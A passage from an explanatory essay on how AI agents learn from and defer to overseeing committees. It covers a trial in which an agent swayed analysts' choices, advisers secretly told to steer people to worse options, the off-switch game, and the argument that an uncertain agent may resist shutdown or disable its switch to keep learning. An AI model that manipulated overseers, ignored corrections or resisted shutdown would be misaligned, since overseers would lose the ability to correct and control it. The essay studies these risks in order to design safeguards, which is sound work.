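The method requires the learner to know which features the committee cares about, how far each is really present, and what the committee believes after each observation. Lang and Forré concede that developers cannot specify all this exactly, since they don't even have a list of the features people use. They prove that a substitute model can replace the true one if it is complete and "covers" the true one, which means that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building the substitute from foundation models, which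 are large general-purpose models such as language models, but this proposal is preliminary and untested. A model with more features is more likely to cover the committee's real concerns, but it also needs more varied feedback to be complete.

A learner with a wrong model of what the committee believes can mistake a real preference for an error. Suppose the committee knew that the first repair had failed, but gave it an 8 because the deadline mattered more that week. A learner that thought the report had fooled the committee would conclude that the 8 was for a successful repair. Developers could reduce this risk by asking members to record, with each rating, what they think the agent did.

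### A trial with 50 analysts

A belief model of this kind treats the committee's values as fixed, whatever the agent does. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with a randomised trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

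They recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing an advisory service run by a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. The analysts had to make four decisions before they could recommend anything:

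- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time or statistically adjusted levels
- whether to assess the enrolled farms or the whole membership
- whether to weight farms equally or by production

Each of these choices could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to the Chinese news report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026). The choices could therefore determine whether the service met the board's threshold.

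For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when 50% would mean no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The direct effect of the agent's side on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's sides on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the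 more common recommendation.

Afterwards, the analysts could usually say correctly what they had decided, and 52% felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Professionals denied this sort of influence before AI agents existed. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted it, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

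*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports limitations that the researchers acknowledge. They explicitly told the agent to take a side and used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

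Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. Someone with no strong view may reasonably accept a competent colleague's suggestion. The agent seems to have helped in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. However, this comparison is much weaker than the randomised one, because only 11 people worked without AI and they had chosen to.

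Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected the analysts, though a trial this small could easily miss a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) observed 20 professionals using an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less. Expertise may help people catch errors more than it helps them resist a one-sided case for a defensible option.

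A committee's job is to check the agent rather than work alongside it, so its members may be harder to sway than these analysts. But they could be easier to sway if they spend only a few minutes on each case, since the analysts spent about an hour on theirs.

### Corrections that contain the agent's own leanings

An agent can favour particular options even without hidden instructions. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran the agent without hidden instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

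Suppose a committee has no view of its own on some question and follows the agent as often as the analysts did. If the agent always favours option A, the record will show A 86% of the time. Under the softmax model with β = 1, a learner will conclude that the committee values A more than B by

ln(0.86 / 0.14) ≈ 1.8

If the agent had always favoured B, the learner would have concluded the opposite, so its estimate of the committee's preference measures the agent's preference instead. Training on this record gives the agent no reason to stop favouring A, so the next round of rulings will probably look the same.

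The same influence can invalidate the tests. If the committee reads the agent's proposals before it rules on new cases, the agent will agree with 86% of the rulings on this question even if it has learned nothing about the committee. The committee's written reasons may not reveal the problem, because members may repeat the agent's arguments as their own.

An agent with a hidden aim could do more harm by steering people to options that are worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Each participant rated four ways of handling an ordinary decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers secretly instructed to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people would prefer one roughly five- to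 eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% of the people who consulted one version of these advisers called it helpful, compared with 79% for a version that also used established influence tactics and 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Training an agent to predict such helpfulness ratings would do little to discourage it from steering people.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

The analysts worked with the agent for about an hour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use also wears down the abilities oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading closely and start relying on shortcuts, such as trusting code that passes its tests. They practise the underlying work less, so they lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem the irony of automation: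 the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare moments when they must step in.

Training can then make the problem worse. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation is fluent. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, the agent learns to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. As overseers get used to such plans, they check them less carefully, and their approvals become even less reliable evidence that a plan is good. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval that no longer depends on careful scrutiny.

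One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also cite users' own reports that their attention flags, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. These are fairly weak grounds for predicting what will happen to a committee over several years.

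Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and logs would partly solve the problem, but warn that people rarely study explanations in detail and that an explanation can itself bias the reader. Better software also can't make up for a long shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

The last objection is that AI systems will align so well with human preferences that they will no longer need close oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences cannot be the remedy if the people expressing those preferences are tired or too trusting. They would train on approvals only if developers also audit those approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent.

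This last reply seems right for any agent that learns from a committee's corrections. The feedback loop as a whole is still a hypothesis, though. Mitchell and colleagues present evidence for several of its steps but do not follow an agent and its overseers through repeated rounds of training.

### Getting better corrections

The simplest remedy is for members to record a judgement before they see the agent's. Cornelißen reports that in the trial, the agent stated its side first on 77% of the decisions, when many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet. An early judgement preserves what people thought beforehand, though they can still change their minds, as the 60% who switched show. Developers should keep both the early and the final ruling. A member may switch because the agent pointed out a real error, and the high rate of flaws among analysts who worked without AI suggests that first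 judgements are not always better. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a busy committee might skip this step unless the software requires it.

The agent could also make the best case for each option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest this because their agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) recommends standing instructions that make the agent do so. The trial did not test either remedy.

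Developers can measure the agent's influence by copying the trial's design. On a sample of cases where either option would be acceptable, they could choose at random which one the agent recommends, with the committee's agreement in advance. Suppose the committee follows the agent with probability d, and otherwise decides for itself and picks option A with probability q. Then

share choosing A when the agent favours A = d + (1 − d)q

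share choosing A when the agent favours B = (1 − d)q

and the difference between the two shares is d. In the trial, the difference was 72 percentage points. If a committee chose A 90% of the time when the agent favoured it and 30% of the time when the agent favoured B, d would be 0.6 and q would be 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The committee would therefore have a real preference for A, but a weaker one than the 90% suggests. The calculation assumes that the agent's influence is equally strong in both directions.

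Developers can test the committee's attention by inserting known faults into the agent's proposals and counting how many the committee catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed faults as a signal that reviewers need a break, a different task or more training. The results can also improve the agent's learning. In the earlier example of a software release, the committee's silence raised the probability of a preference for speed from 50% to 88%, assuming the committee read every proposal. If it caught 14 of 20 planted faults, a learner might assume that it reads about 70% of proposals, and the same silence would raise the probability only to 68%. Separate counts for mornings and afternoons would have exposed the committee that flipped coins when tired.

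Such tests are limited because members may read the material and still miss a subtle planted fault, and may catch more faults if they know to look. The tests also can't cover choices between defensible options, where the agent had so much influence in the trial, because those choices have no known answers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking review times too, since faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate may mean that people have stopped paying attention. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to meet the measure rather than review well.

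Some remedies change the reviewer's workload. Anthropic has added a mode to Claude Code in which the user reviews the agent's whole plan before work starts, instead of approving each action. This should reduce interruptions, but it also lets the agent argue for its plan before the user has thought about alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular practice without AI, and using reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. These proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, so their effect on the corrections an agent learns from remains uncertain.

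Majority voting can cancel individual mistakes, but only if the members don't all make the same ones. If three members each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The same arithmetic can strengthen an agent's influence. If each member reads the agent's proposal and follows it 86% of the time, the majority will follow it about 95% of the time, even if they vote in private. To prevent this, members have to vote before they see the agent's proposal and before they hear from one another.

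## When the agent should decide and when it should ask

An agent can seldom be certain of a preference it has inferred. Suppose the coin-flip committee's rulings leave the agent 90% sure that the committee has the CARA preference with a = 0.01. The agent assigns the other 10% to the power function u(x) = x^0.716, which fits the same record. It must now choose between a sure $100 and a coin flip for $1,000. The flip is worth about $69 to a committee with the CARA preference and about $380 to one with the power function.

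| Agent's choice | Loss if CARA is right (90%) | Loss if the power function is right (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $31 | nothing | 0.9 × 31 ≈ $28 |
| Take the $100 | nothing | $280 | 0.1 × 280 = $28 |

The expected losses are almost equal, even though the agent is 90% sure that the committee would take the $100. A reliable answer from the committee would let the agent avoid both losses, so the answer is worth about $28. The agent should ask if the question takes up less than $28 of the committee's time. If it expects ten such choices, one answer settles them all and is worth about $280.

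An unreliable answer is worth less. If the committee answers correctly 90% of the time and the agent follows the answer, the expected loss is

0.1 × (0.9 × 31 + 0.1 × 280) ≈ $5.60

so asking saves only about $22. If the committee answers at random, asking saves nothing.

These calculations assume that losing a dollar is equally bad whichever preference the committee has, which the agent can't confirm from the committee's choices. Suppose the agent scales both utility functions to run from 0 for nothing to 1 for $1,000. The expected loss is then 0.119 for gambling and 0.031 for playing safe, so the near tie disappears and the agent should take the $100 if it can't ask. Developers face the same choice of scale when they add up the utilities of different committee members. Dollars are convenient because the cost of a question is also in dollars.

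### Why uncertainty makes an agent accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to the bluntest kind of correction, switching a robot off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Going ahead is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

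The robot wants only what is good for the person. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the smaller of these two amounts:

P(U > 0) × average U when U is positive

P(U < 0) × average loss when U is negative

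In the coin-flip example, the action is to gamble, and being switched off corresponds to taking the sure $100. U is then +$280 with 10% probability and −$31 with 90% probability, so the formula gives about $28 as the value of asking again. The robot accepts correction because the human's information raises its expected payoff, which is also why it would pay for advice.

Advice is useful only if it depends on the facts. A robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which strikes good and bad plans alike. A person who makes mistakes is somewhere between a perfect adviser and lightning. Suppose an overseer judges actions correctly 95% of the time. If the robot is certain that an action is worth 10 points, waiting for approval lowers the expected result to 9.5. But if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the action would do 20 points of harm, acting at once yields 4 points on average,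 and waiting yields

0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 7.4

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ²S − |μ|C

Here C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how sharply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and less when corrections are frequent and arbitrary. Their example of a robot that should not wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler would judge poorly when to press the off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related proof that a robot overseen by an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain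 about what the person wants.

Developers can't make an agent safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible. A very uncertain agent can't tell which proposal to bring to the committee. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

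### When inferring beats obeying

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and can follow it or do something else. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the options, such as cost or speed, then takes the action that is best by that estimate.

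They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes gives wrong orders. For example, an agent that had learned the coin-flip committee's preference from its morning rulings could turn down a bad gamble that the tired afternoon committee had approved.

In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned the person's preferences, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying, but it took longer to learn because the orders were weaker evidence of those preferences.

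These gains can become losses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an agent assumes that the committee judges suppliers only by price and speed, and always prefers cheaper and faster ones. The committee tells it to use the slower, more expensive of two suppliers because the other has a poor safety record. No weights on price and speed can explain this order, so the agent will treat it as a mistake and choose the unsafe supplier. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to include too many features than too few.

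They also propose a way to detect missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether any preference in its model could explain that order on its own. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders was enough for this method to reduce the harm from missing features, and it did not hurt long-run performance when no features were missing. The test can still overlook a feature that matters only in unfamiliar cases. If every supplier in the trial period had a good safety record, the agent would pass the test and still choose an unsafe supplier later.

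How the robot estimates preferences also matters. It can choose the single preference that makes the person's orders most probable, or it can average over all possible preferences, weighted by probability. Averaging is better if the model is right. But choosing a single preference makes the robot at least as likely to follow a first order, and the robot's actions don't change if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues therefore favour some methods that are less than optimal in theory. They eventually want robots to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but until then they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

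### Deference that fades with confidence

Asking is worth less as the agent becomes more certain. An answer about the $1,000 flip is worth $28 at 90% confidence in CARA, $2.80 at 99%, and 28 cents at 99.9%. If each question costs the committee $5 of its time, the agent will stop asking once it is about 98% sure.

This is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified. But an agent can become 99.9% sure of the wrong preference, for example by counting copied rulings as independent evidence. Suppose the committee actually has the power function and replaces the agent's choice of a sure $100 with the gamble. If the agent thinks the committee makes mistakes 5% of the time, this correction raises the probability of the power function only from 0.1% to 1.9%. The agent still expects to do better by taking the $100, so it will ignore the correction if it is allowed to. A second, independent correction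 raises the probability to 27%, and the agent then accepts the gamble. If the agent had started with a probability of zero, no number of corrections would have raised it.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), it was a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Russell co-wrote the papers on the off-switch game and on obedience.

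For example, suppose a powerful agent thinks that people have one of two very different sets of values, each with 50% probability. Committing to one set scores 100 points if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong, an average of 50. A compromise scores 40 either way. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue their own values less skilfully and score 60. Shutting down is therefore better, on average, than anything else the agent can do right away.

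But the agent can also avoid shutdown, watch the people until it knows which values they have, and then achieve nearly 100 points. An agent that expects to learn this later has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their result. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether the person presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide.

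Developers could try to prevent this by designing the agent to believe that it can never learn which values are right. According to Arbital, the agent would then lose its reason to defer. It defers because it thinks people's behaviour depends on their true values, and if it does, the agent can learn those values by watching people.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that an agent which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer to them. If it resists shutdown because shutdown really would be worse for people, they have lost nothing by their own standards. On this view, the danger comes from an agent whose initial set of possible values leaves out the right ones, so developers should make sure they are included. Some defenders add that complete certainty may be a long way off, and that an agent with some remaining doubt could be useful and correctable until then.

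Arbital agrees that an agent certain to learn the right values would need no off switch, but objects that nobody knows how to build such an agent. People want to be able to correct an agent mainly in case its developers got something wrong, and an agent's uncertainty protects only against errors that the agent considers possible. The supplier example shows the same weakness on a small scale. If an agent answers to a committee, the committee's veto should therefore be enforced through permissions the agent can't change, so that the veto works even when the agent is sure.

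### A game of asking and overseeing

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a control layer to a trained agent without changing the agent itself. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the layer chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. This approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences or to infer them.

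| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Layer acts | the action goes ahead | the action goes ahead |
| Layer asks | the action goes ahead | the human can replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can intervene only if the layer asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations where forcing a correction would be impractical, so that safety depends on whether the layer asks.

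They look for conditions under which the human can safely let the layer act more often. One condition is that the game has a "potential", a single shared score that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The other, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that the part of the human's payoff left out of the shared score does not fall when the layer acts instead of asking.

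If both conditions hold, a switch from asking to acting that benefits the layer can't harm the human. For example, if the switch raises the layer's payoff by 3 points, the shared score must also have risen by 3. If the human also saves 1 point of effort by not having to answer, the human gains 4 in total. But suppose instead that answering questions is worth 5 points to the human because it keeps them in practice. The ask-burden assumption is then false, and the switch leaves the human 2 points worse off. A committee that loses its skills when the agent stops consulting it would be in this position.

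The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the layer and the human the same payoff. Overman and Bayati use a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then almost trivial, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other equally. The difficult part is to write a payoff that captures what the human cares about, including a list of which actions are unsafe. They also prove a weaker guarantee for payoffs that differ slightly. If each player's private payoff adds or subtracts at most κ per step, and γ is the weight on the next step compared with the current one, the human can lose no more than

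4κ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, that is 400 times κ, so small differences could add up to a substantial loss over a long task.

Overman and Bayati tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses software tools. The user's instructions left out something important, as in "Place my first trade on Binance", which doesn't specify what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to play the control layer and the other to play the human. They used 114 scenarios for training and tested the models on the other 30.

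| | Layer asks | Simulated human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These averages over ten training runs show that two models can learn to coordinate without a separate message channel. They don't show how real people would behave, which the researchers leave to future work. They also designed the scenarios so that a step was always safe when the layer asked and the simulated human oversaw it. A real committee might be tired or approve whatever the agent proposed.

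### Predicting the committee instead of convening it

Asking a committee to review a proposal may seem unnecessary if the agent can predict its verdict. Some researchers argue that a committee is a physical system like any other, so a sufficiently good predictor could work out its verdict and treat the prediction as feedback. They add that a real meeting gives the agent a chance to manipulate the members, whereas a prediction can stay inside the agent's decision process. They would have the agent learn a version of human values that is robust to people's inconsistencies and disagreements.

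Others reply that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate and whether the agent had learned the right values. They accept that people could give less input after a successful check, but think the checks should continue because people's values change and an agent's behaviour may drift. An agent that knows it is being tested may also behave differently afterwards. They are mainly concerned with people's role in training, evaluating and monitoring agents, and don't insist that a person approve every decision.

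This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about how much checking is enough. Suppose an agent predicts the committee's verdicts on thousands of routine proposals, and the committee rules on a random 300 of them without seeing the predictions. If all 300 match, the developers can be 95% confident that the agent is wrong about fewer than 1% of such proposals. But they learn little about other kinds of proposal, or about the same kind after the committee's priorities change.

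A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged whether 200 actions were correct. They agreed 95.5% of the time, but both marked nearly every action as correct, so they would have agreed about 94.6% of the time by chance. Similarly, if a committee approves 97% of proposals, a predictor that always outputs "approve" will be right 97% of the time and miss every veto. Developers should therefore check the predictor's accuracy on vetoes separately.

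An agent that accurately predicts a tired committee's decision also reproduces the committee's mistakes. It could instead predict what the committee would decide if rested and well informed, but no actual meeting would directly confirm that prediction. A real decision is also a less reliable check on the agent's predictions if the agent influenced it, as in the trial where analysts mostly adopted the agent's side.

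### How well models match expert judgement

Whether an agent can stand in for its overseers depends on the task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart.

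The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. No other model scored clearly above chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, based on comparing the researcher's preferences with scores from others who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

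The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank most of them. Fable 5 did better on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, at 69%. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to focus on how well each one answered it, although the researchers were instructed not to. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the order of the proposals changed.

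Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences as examples, which helped some models but not others. The models' written explanations often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, rather than on what made a proposal good. A model that does this is closer to copying the researchers' decisions than to inferring what they value.

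The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. Agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and was higher still for pairs with a large gap in scores. The 77% therefore applies to relatively clear cases. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More reasoning might well help, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used less.

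Research proposals are among the hardest things to judge, and none of these models had trained on a long record of one committee's decisions. An agent might predict a committee's rulings on coin flips almost perfectly but fail to predict how it would judge a research proposal. Developers need to measure the agent's accuracy separately for each kind of decision before they let its predictions replace a meeting.

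### How much reliance each agent warrants

A copier and an agent that has inferred the committee's preference need people for different things.

| Situation | Copier | Preference learner |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | random audits | random audits |
| A new kind of case | a ruling before it acts | a ruling if the plausible preferences disagree |
| Very high stakes | a ruling before it acts | a ruling, even if the agent is fairly confident |
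| The committee's values change | new rulings on each kind of case | a few rulings to update the estimate |

The copier needs a ruling on each new kind of case because it has no estimate of what the committee values. It can notice that a case looks unfamiliar, but it can't calculate how bad a mistake would be for the committee. A learner can act alone on a new case when the same action is best under every preference it considers plausible, as with the choice between $600 and a coin flip for $1,000. It only needs to ask when the best action depends on which of those preferences is right and the difference matters.

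When the stakes are high, asking can be worthwhile even if the agent is confident. Suppose it must choose between a sure $100,000 and a coin flip for $1 million. If it is 99.9% sure that the committee has the CARA preference, taking the $100,000 still carries a 0.1% chance of losing about $280,000 in value. The expected loss is $280, so a question that costs $5 is well worth asking. At a thousandth of the stakes, the expected loss would be only 28 cents, and the same question would not be worth asking. Because the agent may also be wrong about its own reliability, developers should require it to ask whenever the stakes exceed a set limit, however confident it is.

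Audits help detect changes in what the committee wants. For example, if the organisation loses most of its savings, the committee may become more cautious with every kind of gamble. A learner can revise its estimate of *a* after a few new rulings on $100 flips and apply the new value at other prizes, while the copier would need new rulings for each prize. A learner that had become certain of the old preference would treat the new rulings as mistakes, so developers should design it to expect preferences to change sometimes.

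The amount of supervision should also depend on the agent's recent performance. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found from records of coding agents at work that recent errors helped predict when more would occur. The analysis is exploratory, and its test set contained only 52 errors, but a second dataset of 950 agent runs gave a similar result. In simulations, a policy that moved control between the human and the agent based on recent errors and costs did better than leaving either in charge throughout. The simulations assumed that human checking makes one error less likely to lead to another.

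A committee could apply this by reviewing every action for a while after a serious error, then returning to random audits once the agent had worked without mistakes. Until developers have tested the agent on new stakes and odds, they can't tell whether it is a copier or a learner, so they should supervise it as a copier and require a ruling on every new kind of case.
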